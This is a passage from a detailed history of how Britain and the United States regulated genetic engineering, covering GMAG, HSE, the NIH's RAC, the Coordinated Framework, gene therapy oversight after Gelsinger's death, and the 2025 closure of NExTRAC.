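The regulations came into force on 1 August 1978. Anyone planning such work had to notify both GMAG and HSE, regardless of who funded it. The regulations also extended the legal meaning of "work" to cover people without an employer, such as research students. Britain could therefore regulate all such work under existing law, while the US Congress had failed to pass a new statute to do the same.

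The regulations did not oblige anyone to follow GMAG's advice, but the advice had force because the 1974 act already required employers to protect people from risk as far as was reasonably practicable. Taylor, who was secretary to the committee that replaced GMAG, writes in *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms* that HSE's inspectors used GMAG's guidance as the standard for judging whether a laboratory had done so. A laboratory that ignored the advice and then had an accident would have struggled to defend itself in court.

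HSE had to inspect a laboratory before any Category III or IV work began. It could visit other laboratories unannounced, but by January 1979 it had only three specialist inspectors and no regular programme of return visits. A researcher with clearance for a Category II experiment could have moved on to a riskier one without telling anybody. HSE thought this unlikely, partly because scientists publish their work and colleagues would notice. But publication exposes a breach only after the experiment is over.

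The regulations also covered only the making of modified organisms, not the use of the resulting products. When asked about this omission in June 1978, an employment minister replied that the 1974 act already protected workers and the public (Hansard, 1978). Taylor later listed the omission among the reasons for replacing the regulations.

### Multiplying three chances

The first containment categories, like the American ones, rested largely on how closely the source of the DNA was related to humans. In November 1978 GMAG published a different method in *Nature* and asked for comments. Sydney Brenner, who had proposed using weakened bacteria at Asilomar, had outlined it. The method starts with an organism that has already escaped and breaks the path to harm into three steps, which UNIDO's *An International Approach to Biotechnology Safety*, a review for the United Nations' industrial development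 agency, defines as follows:

- Access is the chance that the organism enters a human body and reaches cells it could affect.
- Expression is the chance that the foreign gene works there, for instance by making its protein.
- Damage is the chance that the protein then harms the body.

Multiplying the three gives the overall risk, provided that each figure assumes the previous step has happened.

Take a laboratory that wants to copy a human hormone gene in *E. coli* K-12 only to study the DNA. The numbers here are illustrative. Put access at one in a thousand (10⁻³). Bacteria rarely read human genes correctly without help, so put expression at one in a million (10⁻⁶). Put damage at one in a thousand. The overall risk is then:

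10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹²

A company that wants to sell the hormone has to make the bacteria produce it, which raises expression to 1:

10⁻³ × 1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

The company's experiment is a million times riskier than the other, although both use the same gene and bacterium. If the company switched to a disabled strain with an access figure of 10⁻⁶, the experiment's overall risk would fall to 10⁻⁹.

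This made the reason for each precaution clearer than the old categories had. It also lowered containment requirements for the many academic researchers who only wanted copies of a gene, which left companies that needed the protein at a relative disadvantage.

The weakness was that nobody could measure most of these chances. GMAG asked local safety committees only for approximate orders of magnitude, which its own technical panel then checked. When *Nature* examined the scheme, different people gave the same experiment very different numbers but ranked the experiments in much the same order. A reliable ranking identifies the experiments that need the most containment, but it doesn't show how much risk is acceptable at each level. Francis Rolleston, who regulated recombinant DNA work in Canada, argued that scientists should estimate the risks and the public should help decide how much risk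 is acceptable.

GMAG tried the scheme alongside the old categories and then adopted it, and its successors kept it for years. The University of York's guidance now describes the scheme as insufficient because it often did not reliably indicate the containment needed, especially for newer and more complex modifications. A University of Oxford risk assessment form still has boxes for the three values, but they are optional and apply only to disabled *E. coli*.

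### Company secrets and the union members

Companies feared that describing an experiment to GMAG would count as disclosure and prevent them from getting a patent. They also worried that the six members who represented management or employees might have links with rival firms. Members had signed the Official Secrets Act, but people doubted that it protected commercial information. The four union members accepted that companies had secrets to keep but refused to sign any agreement that could stop them from doing their duty to the workers they represented.

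On 16 December 1977 GMAG adopted a compromise for a six-month trial. A company could ask the chairman to treat a proposal as commercially sensitive. If he agreed, only members with no conflicting interest who had signed a confidentiality declaration would see it. According to Hansard (1978), the union members abstained from the vote and had not signed by late January. One member of Parliament asked by what authority Wolstenholme had "banned" them. Shirley Williams replied that the full group would still consider most proposals. GMAG also obtained an assurance that submitting a plan to it would not invalidate a later patent.

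After a year, GMAG called the scheme "not ideal" but workable. In 1979, a parliamentary select committee complained that GMAG had "apparently first and second class members". Shirley Williams answered that probably no country had gone further in regulating private research of such commercial value.

Russell sides with her because the procedure affected few proposals and, he thinks, union members were unlikely to judge the technical details anyway. He argues that they could still guarantee that somebody had assessed the experiment. This is a weak defence of the exclusion, because a member who hasn't seen a proposal can't vouch for how well others assessed it. He defends the whole arrangement more convincingly on the grounds that Britain examined industrial experiments that most other countries could examine only through voluntary cooperation, and that HSE could inspect the laboratories regardless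 of who had read the proposal.

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry and the chemical company ICI both asked for HSE to take over from GMAG. The association said that having to disclose plans put British researchers at a "grave disadvantage". Yet both organisations acknowledged that GMAG answered their submissions quickly.

Historians also disagree about how accountable GMAG was. Susan Wright argues that the Official Secrets Act left British committees without even "an illusion of openness". Russell agrees that much of the system worked in secret, but he calls GMAG a brave and quite successful attempt at legitimacy and thinks union support kept wider public concern down. Both can be right, because the unions gave outsiders a reason to trust decisions they could not watch. The removal of Ravetz and the confidentiality rule were therefore more damaging than they would have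 been in an open committee.

### The handover to the safety regulator

As fears about the technique faded, people worried more about British competitiveness. At a conference in Kent in April 1979, British scientists met Americans who had just won looser rules at home. Sir John Kendrew recalled the Americans "trying almost to steam roller us" into abandoning regulation. An influential report on biotechnology then urged GMAG to consider whether having stricter controls than other countries would hurt British industry. The Conservative government elected in 1979 left GMAG's membership broadly as it was, although the party's education spokesman had earlier questioned the need for union representatives.

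GMAG ended when its members' terms ran out on 29 February 1984. Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group* records that ministers told Parliament the hazards, "though real, are less than had been feared", and that the growth of large industrial processes called for new arrangements. An Advisory Committee on Genetic Manipulation under the Health and Safety Commission replaced GMAG. UNIDO interprets the move as a decision that the ordinary workplace regulator could handle any unusual risk the work posed.

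Much of GMAG's system survived its closure. Sir Robert Williams, whose working party had proposed GMAG, was the new committee's first chair. Employers and unions kept seats, and all but one of GMAG's advisory notes stayed in force. The duty to notify HSE did not depend on GMAG's existence, so the legal controls remained.

*The Genetic Manipulation Regulations 1989* took effect that November and extended the law to cover the use and release of modified organisms as well as their construction. By Taylor's account, they also turned GMAG's guidance on risk assessment and local safety committees into legal duties. Britain replaced the rules for laboratories and other contained work in 1993, 2000 and 2014.

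HSE now regulates this work under *The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014*, which ministers made partly under the same 1974 act. The regulations sort work into four classes of risk. A laboratory must notify HSE before it first uses its premises for genetic modification. After that, it doesn't have to notify HSE of individual projects in class 1, where the risk is negligible, but it must do so for class 2. Projects in classes 3 and 4 need HSE's consent, according to HSE's *GMOs and the law*. HSE therefore has a formal power to refuse the riskiest work, which GMAG never had. The safest work gets less central scrutiny than it did in 1978.

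HSE says a notification must include the local safety committee's comments on the risk assessment. HSE keeps a public register, and applicants may ask HSE to withhold information. They must tell HSE when a claim to confidentiality no longer holds, for example because they have published the work. HSE's *Guidance from the Scientific Advisory Committee on Genetic Modification* warns that two of its six parts have not matched the regulations since October 2014.

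## Companies and field trials: where the US committee's authority ended

Unlike British companies, American companies had to notify the national government of recombinant DNA work only if they took NIH money for it. The 1978 revision of the Guidelines extended their coverage to every recombinant DNA experiment at an institution that received NIH funds for such research, even if someone else paid for the experiment. This closed a gap at universities but still left out companies without NIH grants.

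In May 1979 the RAC voted 9 to 6, with six abstentions, to support compulsory compliance by institutions without NIH funding. Califano went ahead with a voluntary scheme instead. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes a Senate bill of January 1980 that would have required anyone not covered by the Guidelines to notify the government of their genetic engineering work. Congress did not act on it.

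### Trade secrets in a public committee

The voluntary scheme became Part VI of the Guidelines in January 1980. A company that took part had its own biosafety committee, registered its projects with the NIH and applied for approval wherever a university would have needed it. The Office of Technology Assessment, which studied technical questions for Congress, examined the scheme in 1981 and found several weaknesses.

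The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release their records on request, with an exception for trade secrets, and companies feared that the NIH would interpret that exception more narrowly than they did. Part VI therefore let a company show its records to the health department's information officer before submitting them. If the officer thought the department would have to release them, the company got them back. In effect, a company could withhold information as a trade secret even when the department disagreed that it was one.

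The RAC discussed company applications in closed session. Some members objected and stayed away, so the committee lost their expertise on these proposals. GMAG had run into a similar problem with its union members.

### The ten-litre limit

The ban on growing more than ten litres of a culture hardly affected most academic researchers, but nobody could supply diabetics with insulin from ten-litre batches. The 1978 revision let the NIH director make exceptions if scientists had rigorously characterised the DNA and shown that it contained no harmful sequences. The NIH itself judged whether a company's application met this standard.

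The RAC began reviewing these applications in September 1979. At first a company had to describe its laboratory practices and containment equipment. In April 1980 the NIH published recommendations for large-scale work, which included special containment levels, a biological safety officer and, for work at the P3 level, health checks on workers. That September the RAC stopped asking for details of the equipment. It still examined the biology and assigned a containment level, but the company's own biosafety committee decided whether the plant met that level. Companies needed new approval each time they scaled up the same process, which many in industry considered pointless.

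For more than a year, until a specialist joined in January 1981, the RAC reviewed companies' submissions without an expert in industrial fermentation. At its March 1980 meeting, members weren't sure which federal or state safety rules already covered the drug industry's fermentation tanks. Members also worried that companies would treat the committee's review as official approval. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", with neither the benefits of regulation nor those of being left alone.

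The reviews don't seem to have delayed insulin much. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Eli Lilly's human insulin four years after engineered *E. coli* first produced it, according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*, a book chapter from the mid-1980s. New drugs typically took six to eight years. A later edition of the NIH Guidelines kept the ten-litre figure as a threshold rather than a ban. Under its *Appendix K-I. Selection of Physical Containment Levels*, larger cultures had to meet one of four large-scale containment levels.

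### Did companies comply?

Johnson wrote in 1982 that most industries had decided to follow the Guidelines, and the Office of Technology Assessment had found no evidence that any company was breaking them. But hardly anybody could have found such evidence. The NIH had made some early approvals conditional on a right to inspect, and had carried out at least one inspection. Under the procedures of September 1980, RAC members could visit a plant only to gather information, and the NIH could not have punished a company for any breach they found.

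Companies did have reasons to comply. If an accident had led to a lawsuit, a court would probably have judged negligence by the Guidelines. Firms also wanted to avoid a new statute, and drug manufacturers already took similar precautions to keep their products pure. Most companies therefore probably roughly followed the rules, but this is weak evidence that the RAC changed their behaviour. The Office of Technology Assessment worried more about firms that would enter the field later, since they would not remember the threat of legislation and would be trying to catch up.

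The Guidelines did delay some American work. Two European groups gained about a year's lead in cloning the hepatitis B virus while the NIH prohibited that work, and some American drug companies had to wait until they had built better containment facilities.

By the mid-1980s the voluntary arrangement was weakening. Several companies had bypassed the RAC and sent their proposals to the agency that would regulate the finished product.

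### The frost-preventing bacteria

Some bacteria that live on leaves help ice form, which worsens frost damage. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, deleted the gene responsible. They hoped to protect crops by spraying them with the altered bacteria, which would displace the natural ones. Harmless mutants of this kind already occurred in nature, but the researchers expected the engineered version to be more stable.

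The 1978 revision let the NIH director waive the original ban on releasing engineered organisms. The director suggested that the RAC might write clearer standards for these waivers, but it never did. By the spring of 1983, the director had approved field tests of modified corn at Stanford and of modified tomato and tobacco plants at Cornell, but technical problems prevented both.

Lindow and Panopoulos applied in September 1982 to treat potatoes, tomatoes and beans at six sites. The NIH published a notice and received no comments. At the RAC's meeting in October, members asked about the number of sites, the lack of information and possible effects on rainfall. They voted 7 to 5 in favour, with two abstentions, but the director postponed a decision. In response to the committee's doubts, and before anyone went to court, the researchers reduced the plan to one site. The RAC approved the new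 plan 19 to 0 in April 1983, and the director gave final approval on 1 June.

That September the Foundation on Economic Trends, a public interest group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued with several other plaintiffs. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires a federal agency to write a detailed environmental impact statement before any major action that significantly affects the environment. If the agency isn't sure whether the effects will be significant, it writes a shorter environmental assessment to find out. The NIH had written neither document for this experiment.

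In May 1984, days before the Berkeley trial was due to start, Judge John Sirica blocked it and barred the NIH from approving any other release. In February 1985, the D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985) allowed the NIH to approve other releases but kept the Berkeley trial blocked until there was a proper assessment.

The judges objected mainly to how the NIH had treated the dispersal of engineered organisms. The NIH had itself identified this as a possible hazard in its impact statement for the 1976 Guidelines. Yet the only recorded discussion of it in this case was one sentence in the RAC's minutes, taken almost word for word from the researchers' application. According to that sentence, wind or insects might carry some bacteria away, but the numbers would be very small and natural processes would limit their survival. Nobody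 had considered what the surviving bacteria might do. The court emphatically rejected the government's argument that the NIH had merely failed to put its review in a document with the right title.

The court found that the RAC's review, which had satisfied 19 scientists and laypeople, did not show the reasoning the law required. It did not find the experiment dangerous. The committee's membership probably explains part of the review's failure. In February 1984, a congressional subcommittee chaired by Albert Gore had concluded that the RAC lacked the expertise and the jurisdiction to judge environmental hazards adequately.

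The lawsuit also showed the limits of enforcing the rules through funding. The 1984 order did not cover private firms, because they didn't need the NIH's approval. *Regulation for the Deliberate Release of Biotechnology Products* (Howland, 1987) reports that two companies, Cetus Madison and Biotechnica, apparently suspended their field tests anyway. In June 1985, another federal ruling confirmed that the NIH could review companies' proposals but did not have to, according to the Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter.

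The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had meanwhile found a law that did bind companies. The federal pesticide act covers any substance intended to prevent or repel a pest, and from 1984 the EPA applied it to frost-preventing bacteria. The agency had let people test pesticides on up to ten acres without a permit, but in 1985 it began to require notice of even small trials of engineered microbes.

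Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company working on similar bacteria, got an experimental permit. The Foundation on Economic Trends sued again and lost. A judge held in March 1986 that the permit complied with the pesticide act, according to the law reporter ELR's summary of *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). But the EPA revoked the permit when officials discovered that the company's scientists had already tested the bacteria outdoors, under the bark of trees on a rooftop. The company paid a fine and later won approval again.

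The company's trial and Lindow's finally took place in 1987, the first outdoor tests of engineered bacteria that American regulators had permitted. The EPA had learned of a breach only afterwards, as the NIH had in the San Francisco insulin case, but the EPA had the power, which the NIH lacked, to fine a company and withdraw its permission to continue.

### The Coordinated Framework of 1986

The dispute over the frost bacteria helped persuade the government to settle who was responsible for what. A White House working group began work in the spring of 1984, published a proposal that December and issued the final version in June 1986 as the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology*. The group concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate. It reasoned that using them would protect the public sooner than waiting for Congress to pass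 a new law, and that no single law seemed likely to suit products as different as drugs, crops and pesticides.

Responsibility therefore depended mainly on what a product was for, rather than on how someone had made it. The table gives the main divisions.

| Product | Lead agency | Main law |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs, medical devices and most foods | FDA | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act |
| Microbes used as pesticides | EPA | Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act |
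| Microbes for other industrial uses, such as breaking down pollutants | EPA | Toxic Substances Control Act |
| Plants and microbes that might be plant pests | Department of Agriculture | Plant Pest Act |
| Animal vaccines | Department of Agriculture | Virus-Serum-Toxin Act |

The agency that funded research was usually responsible for it. Microbial pesticides were an exception, since the EPA had authority over outdoor tests no matter who funded them. If researchers had already submitted an experiment to another agency for review, the NIH could decide that review was enough and drop its own.

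The RAC lost most of its role outside the laboratory. The NIH would still consider companies' voluntary proposals, but only if no other agency had authority to review them. It kept the Guidelines for research at the institutions it funded and continued to review human gene therapy alongside the FDA.

No other committee took over the RAC's wider role. The government first proposed a Biotechnology Science Board with power to review the agencies' work but, according to Hoffmann (1989), settled for a weaker Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee of senior agency officials. This committee wrote common definitions and helped agencies share information, but it could not supervise them or review their decisions on particular products.

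### What the handover gained and lost

The best argument for the handover was that the regulators could legally bind a company that had never applied for a federal grant, and could demand data before a product went on sale. They also had relevant experience. The FDA already inspected factories that made vaccines and similar products, while the RAC met four times a year and had to learn about fermentation as it went. Bernadine Healy, a former White House science official, said the RAC was "neither equipped nor desirous" of reviewing commercial products for the whole government.

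The handover also eased the NIH's conflict of interest as the field's main funder. The NIH director had told the RAC in June 1980 that the agency must avoid becoming a regulator. The Office of Technology Assessment thought another agency might be better suited to oversee the Guidelines.

Critics doubted that the regulators would use their powers well. Representative James Florio called the policy "sham regulation" because the EPA already had more work than it could handle. Its inventory listed more than 60,000 chemicals, and by January 1985 it had acted against existing chemicals only six times. Howland thinks it is unfair to compare biotechnology with chemicals, since many of the chemicals were in use before the EPA had any authority over them, whereas regulators were involved in biotechnology from the start. But she agrees that the agency needed more money. In 1986, congressional auditors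 found that the Department of Agriculture's committee for reviewing recombinant DNA work had no budget, almost no authority and no clear mission.

The old laws also fitted the new products badly. In *Evaluating Oversight Systems for Emerging Technologies*, Kuzma, Najmaie and Larson describe how agencies stretched these laws by treating modified crops as plant pests and modified microbes as toxic chemicals. A crop counted as a possible pest if the plant itself, or an organism that supplied its new DNA, belonged to a listed group. A developer who avoided those groups could therefore fall outside the rule, however novel the crop was.

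Oversight could have gaps even within a single agency. In 1986 the Department of Agriculture licensed a vaccine against pseudorabies, a disease of pigs, made from a live virus from which scientists had deleted a gene. The department's policy required recombinant DNA research to follow the NIH Guidelines, but it said the policy didn't apply because nobody had added any new DNA. Several members of its recombinant DNA committee disagreed. After the Foundation on Economic Trends sued, the department suspended the licence for two weeks while it wrote an environmental assessment. It found no significant impact and let sales continue.

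The other loss was public debate. The RAC announced proposals in advance, usually discussed them in open session and voted on them, while the EPA could choose whether to give public notice of an application for a pesticide trial. This loss was smaller than it might seem, because the RAC had met in private to discuss company secrets, its notice about the frost bacteria had drawn no comments, and the EPA was setting up an advisory committee that would include members of the public. Even so, the RAC had been the one place where people could follow the arguments about drugs, crops and microbes together, and the Coordinated Framework divided those arguments among several agencies.

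Complaints about the divided system continued for decades. Kuzma and her co-authors note that the Department of Agriculture lost two court cases in 2007, one over its inadequate data on modified alfalfa and the other over evidence of environmental harm from trials of modified grass. In 2015 the government told the three main regulators to clarify which of them was responsible for what. The White House's *Building on 30 Years of Experience to Prepare for the Future* (2016) acknowledged that small companies in particular found the system challenging.

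## Gene therapy review, its end in 2019 and the closure of the successor committee

After the Coordinated Framework divided most of biotechnology among other agencies, the RAC kept the important job of reviewing plans for gene therapy, which puts new genetic material into a patient's cells to try to treat a disease. Many researchers prefer the term gene transfer because nearly all of this work was experimental for decades. Until the mid-1990s, researchers at institutions with NIH funding had to defend each plan before the committee in public.

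### From *Splicing Life* to the "Points to Consider"

The White House commissioned a study of human genetic engineering in 1980. That year Martin Cline, who had failed to get approval from his university's ethics committee, took his gene therapy experiment to Italy and Israel. Wolf, Gupta and Kohlhepp (2009), in *Gene Therapy Oversight*, add that he misled the regulators there and the patients about what he was doing.

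The presidential commission's 1982 report, *Splicing Life*, suggested making the RAC independent of agencies that fund research, such as the NIH. At hearings Representative Albert Gore held that year, many participants doubted that a committee inside the NIH could judge the NIH's own research objectively. The Office of Technology Assessment later noted the same conflict of interest but thought existing oversight was adequate. The office saw little difference between conventional medicine and somatic gene therapy, which changes ordinary body cells and so affects only the patient. Germ-line gene therapy changes cells in the ovaries or testes, so the patient's descendants could inherit the changes.

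The RAC stayed inside the NIH. In 1984 it responded to *Splicing Life* by setting up a working group on gene therapy, chaired by the ethicist LeRoy Walters. The group wrote the "Points to Consider", a list of questions for investigators who wanted to test somatic gene therapy. Investigators had to explain the trial's purpose and design, its risks and benefits, and how they would choose patients and obtain consent. The timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) dates the first version to 1985, while Wolf and colleagues date its publication to 1986.

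A gene therapy protocol, the written plan for a trial, then went through four steps:

1. The biosafety committee and the ethics committee at the investigator's institution approved it, sometimes on condition that the RAC considered it too.
2. The NIH published a summary and invited public comment.
3. The working group and then the full RAC discussed it and sent a recommendation to the NIH director.
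4. The director could approve it only after finding that it posed "no significant risk to health or the environment", and then published the decision.

Investigators bound by the NIH Guidelines could not start a trial without the NIH director's approval, so the RAC's advice was close to a power to permit or forbid one.

### The first trials

In 1988 three NIH researchers, French Anderson, Michael Blaese and Steven Rosenberg, submitted the first protocol. They wanted to take tumour-fighting immune cells from cancer patients, add a marker gene and return the cells to the body to see where they went. Although the marker gene would not treat anyone, they needed approval from two ethics committees, two local safety committees, Walters's group (by then the Human Gene Therapy Subcommittee), the full RAC, the NIH director and the FDA.

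Only the subcommittee objected. Its members thought the data did not show the procedure was safe, and asked for more. The researchers refused because they feared that handing over the data would hurt their chances of publishing it, so the subcommittee deferred approval. Anderson took the case to the full RAC, where he contrasted the risk to patients who were already dying with the possible benefit to hundreds of thousands of others. The RAC voted to approve. James Wyngaarden, the NIH director, sent the protocol back to the subcommittee, which this time recommended approval. The FDA approved it soon after.

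Sources differ on whether gene therapy review began in 1988 or 1989. The submission came in 1988, and the Institute of Medicine's timeline puts the RAC's first approval in the same year. The first patient, who was dying of melanoma, received the marked cells in May 1989. The 1989 date probably refers to the end of this process. The first approved trial meant to treat a disease began in 1990, with a four-year-old girl who had severe combined immunodeficiency, an inherited disorder that leaves the immune system unable to fight infection.

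This first case is mixed evidence of the RAC's influence. Its specialists delayed a trial by senior NIH scientists after every other reviewer had let it through. But the full committee was willing to approve the trial without the data those specialists had requested.

### Two agencies reviewing the same trials

The FDA had announced in 1984 that it would regulate gene therapy products under its existing laws on drugs and biologics (which include vaccines and blood products). It could stop a trial or require changes to it, regardless of who funded it. The FDA reviewed applications confidentially, while the RAC discussed them in open meetings.

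As the number of protocols grew, the RAC was reviewing plans identical or very similar to ones it had already approved. In 1991 Anderson warned the committee that the complicated system would push researchers towards private funding, where only the FDA would review their work. The NIH merged the subcommittee back into the RAC in 1992. It also created a "compassionate use" exemption that let doctors treat individual patients without the usual review. A national task force on AIDS wanted to combine the NIH and FDA reviews.

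Under a 1995 agreement, the FDA began to take over the review of individual protocols, and the two bodies jointly decided which ones needed public discussion. They promised to keep holding public discussions on major ethical questions, such as treating a fetus or altering the germ line.

In July 1996 Harold Varmus, the NIH director, proposed abolishing the RAC to end the overlap. After many people objected, he kept the committee but cut it to 15 members and removed its role in approving protocols. From 1997 the FDA alone decided whether a trial could go ahead. The RAC could still discuss novel protocols and hold policy conferences, and it was responsible for keeping information about trials open to the public. Researchers still had to send their protocols to the NIH and report serious adverse events (deaths and other grave harms to patients during a trial).

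Varmus had a reasonable case, because the FDA's authority covered private companies and a second full review added little when a protocol closely resembled an earlier one. But the RAC could now learn about problems only if researchers or the FDA told it.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died from the treatment he received in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. According to Cargill (2026), in *Balancing Progress and Precautions with Emerging Biotechnologies*, his form was mild and existing treatments controlled it fairly well. The trial used an adenovirus, a common respiratory virus, to carry a gene into the body. Other patients had died during gene therapy trials, but his was the first death attributed directly to the virus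 that carried the gene.

It then emerged that six other patients had died in gene therapy research without the NIH's oversight committees hearing of it. The FDA had received reports of all the deaths. According to Wolf and colleagues, researchers were more likely to comply with the FDA's rule because the FDA kept reports confidential, while the NIH did not protect details that companies considered proprietary.

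Some trials enrolled patients who were already dying, so gene therapy may not have caused all six additional deaths. But the NIH needed reports from every trial to tell whether the same harm was appearing in several of them.

Investigators found other failures. The FDA had let the Pennsylvania team change how it gave patients the virus, and had not told the RAC. Wolf and colleagues report that the trial's principal investigator, James Wilson, had founded a company with rights to any treatment that came out of the trial and had not disclosed this. They think Gelsinger might have decided differently had he known. They also note that the public had less opportunity to examine consent procedures after the FDA took over approvals.

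Nobody can say whether the RAC's old powers would have saved him. The committee might have publicly discussed the new way of giving the virus and objected to it, but it might also have waved the change through, as it did the first protocol in 1988. The reporting failure is clearer. The NIH required researchers to report serious harm, but it relied on them to comply and did not notice when they didn't.

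### The reforms after 2000

In October 2000 the NIH changed the order of review so that investigators had to submit a protocol to the RAC before their local biosafety committee could approve it. RAC members voted on whether the protocol raised questions that deserved discussion at one of their quarterly public meetings. Local committees could then use the RAC's comments in their own decisions, which made the advice more useful without giving the RAC a veto.

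For example, two trials on the RAC's 2008 agenda used nanoparticles to carry a gene into patients with advanced cancer. Committee members raised concerns about toxicity, including the known buildup of such particles in healthy lung and heart tissue. The RAC sent these concerns in letters to the investigators and sponsors, who had no duty to act on them.

The NIH and the FDA also aligned their reporting rules. The NIH had required immediate reports of all serious adverse events, including expected ones and those unrelated to the therapy. From December 2001, researchers had to report urgently only events that were serious, unexpected and related to the therapy. They had seven days if the event was fatal or life-threatening and 15 days otherwise. The agencies wanted to focus on the most important reports. But the people running the trial usually made the first judgement about whether the therapy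 had caused the harm, and the narrower rule gave that judgement more weight.

In 2004, to address secrecy, the NIH launched GeMCRIS, a public database of gene therapy trials that showed different users different amounts of detail. The NIH and the FDA agreed to share the reports they received, and the FDA proposed publishing some that it had previously kept confidential.

The FDA could still halt a trial regardless of who funded it, whereas the RAC could only recommend a halt. In September 2002 a patient in a French trial developed symptoms resembling leukaemia. In 2003 the FDA temporarily stopped American trials that used retroviruses, another type of carrier, in blood stem cells, and it eased the restriction later that year.

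### The 2014 review and the end of protocol review

In 2013 the NIH asked the Institute of Medicine whether the RAC still needed to review individual protocols. The following year, a committee led by Lawrence Gostin, a law professor at Georgetown University, reported that it expected gene therapy to keep raising scientific, social and ethical questions but no longer considered every study novel. It judged that the existing regulators could keep trials safe and ethical, and recommended that the RAC review only novel protocols.

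The NIH adopted this approach in 2016. Local ethics and biosafety committees now decided whether to ask for RAC review, and a protocol qualified if it met one of three criteria:

- It posed an unknown risk.
- It relied on preclinical data, such as results from animals, from a model of unknown value.
- It used a delivery method whose toxic effects were not well understood.

The NIH director could also send the RAC a protocol that raised significant scientific, social or ethical concerns. That year the committee publicly reviewed the first protocol for an early-stage trial of immune cells edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place.

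About 1 per cent of protocols went to the RAC under this system. That figure partly reflects who was choosing, so it doesn't show that the other 99 per cent needed no public discussion. One commenter on the next round of changes suggested that RAC members might have picked more protocols if they had been allowed to.

The NIH proposed in August 2018 to end the reviews altogether. Few of the 43 comments it received wholly supported or opposed the plan, which took effect in April 2019. The NIH (2019) argued that the FDA had begun to license gene therapies, that safety oversight had kept pace with the science, and that researchers in no other area of clinical research had to send the same protocols and safety reports to both agencies. It stopped registering gene therapy trials and updating GeMCRIS.

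Some critics objected that gene editing was bringing new unknowns, and that the FDA, the local committees and the public register of clinical trials together could not replace the RAC's open discussions. Others said that local biosafety committees lacked the expertise to review clinical protocols and relied on the RAC for guidance. The NIH replied that there was not enough evidence to justify special treatment for gene therapy. It expected local committees to bring in outside experts when needed, and said that doubting their ability to work without the RAC undermined their authority. This last reply was weak, because having the authority to review a trial doesn't give a committee the knowledge to do so.

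Some commenters were also concerned about the RAC's survival. They wanted to keep its biosafety duties in the NIH Guidelines, arguing that this protected the duties better than a committee charter would. The NIH answered that agencies routinely describe such committees' work in charters, and promised to preserve the RAC's role as a public forum under a new name, NExTRAC.

### A broader committee with less to decide

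NExTRAC had a wider but weaker remit than the RAC. It could consider any emerging technology in biomedical science, including gene editing and synthetic biology, but its charter directed it to areas "for which the NIH requests advice or guidance". Researchers did not have to submit anything to it or wait for its opinion before running an experiment, so it had no regular flow of cases.

Its last charter, on the NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* page, allowed for up to 25 voting members and about two meetings a year. The estimated annual cost was $208,490, plus $212,369 for 0.8 person-years of staff support. The previous charter, from June 2023, had allowed for 1.5 person-years.

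The committee produced four reports:

| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | How to choose which technologies to discuss |
| September 2021 | Gene drives, which spread a chosen trait through a population of organisms |
| September 2023 | Data science and new technologies that collect sensitive data about people |
| November 2025 | Involving the public in the design of clinical research |

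NExTRAC's second report had the clearest effect. The NIH had asked whether its safety rules were adequate for laboratory work on gene drives, and under what conditions it might fund the release of gene-drive organisms. It later revised the NIH Guidelines as a result of the report. NExTRAC could therefore still influence the rules when the NIH wanted advice. The last two reports dealt with data and public trust, which are much broader questions than the particular experiments the RAC had worked on.

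### Closed with a charter in force

In May 2025 Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, emailed the members to say that the committee would close. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, reports that the committee was terminated in June and that the government's database of advisory committees lists cost as the reason. By the charter's estimates, the committee and its staff cost about $421,000 a year, a tiny amount compared with the roughly $39 billion a year the NIH was spending on research grants.

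The NIH then brought the committee back. Bhattacharya announced its "re-establishment" in the NIH's *Charter Amendments, Establishments, Reestablishments, Renewals, and Terminations* (2025), a notice dated 4 September, and declared the committee's work to be in the public interest. The NIH filed the new charter on 24 September, and the members met online for two hours five days later. The NIH's *NExTRAC Meeting Agenda* (2025) set aside the first 25 minutes for a welcome and "Recognition of NExTRAC Accomplishments", and listed the draft report on public involvement next.

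Bhattacharya praised the report, and the members were confused to be holding their last meeting, according to a news story reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. He told them that closing the committee did not mean he was less committed to seeking advice, and that public discussion would continue by other means, though it was unclear which. The NIH probably revived the committee just for this meeting, since a working group had spent two years on the report, the full committee had to consider it, and the law does not let an advisory committee meet without a charter.

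NExTRAC still exists on paper. Its charter runs until September 2027 unless the NIH ends it sooner, and in August 2026 the NIH page still listed a chair and 13 other members. But the committee has effectively closed, because the director has said it will not meet again and only NIH staff can call a meeting. The commenters who distrusted a charter in 2018 were right to worry. Keeping the committee's duties in the Guidelines would not have guaranteed its survival, but the NIH would have had to amend the Guidelines to remove them, and it had sought public comment before doing so in 2019.

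### The wider cuts of 2025

NExTRAC closed along with many other committees after an executive order of February 2025 told agencies to reduce the federal bureaucracy. Counts of the closures differ because they cover different agencies and use different records. Abrams finds that the health department ended 75 of its 273 advisory committees in 2025, while *Nature* counted 77. Of the 75, 49 were at the NIH. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counts 150 closures across the science agencies, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). Scientific American reports that the National Science Foundation closed 14 of its 52 committees and NASA closed six of its 11.

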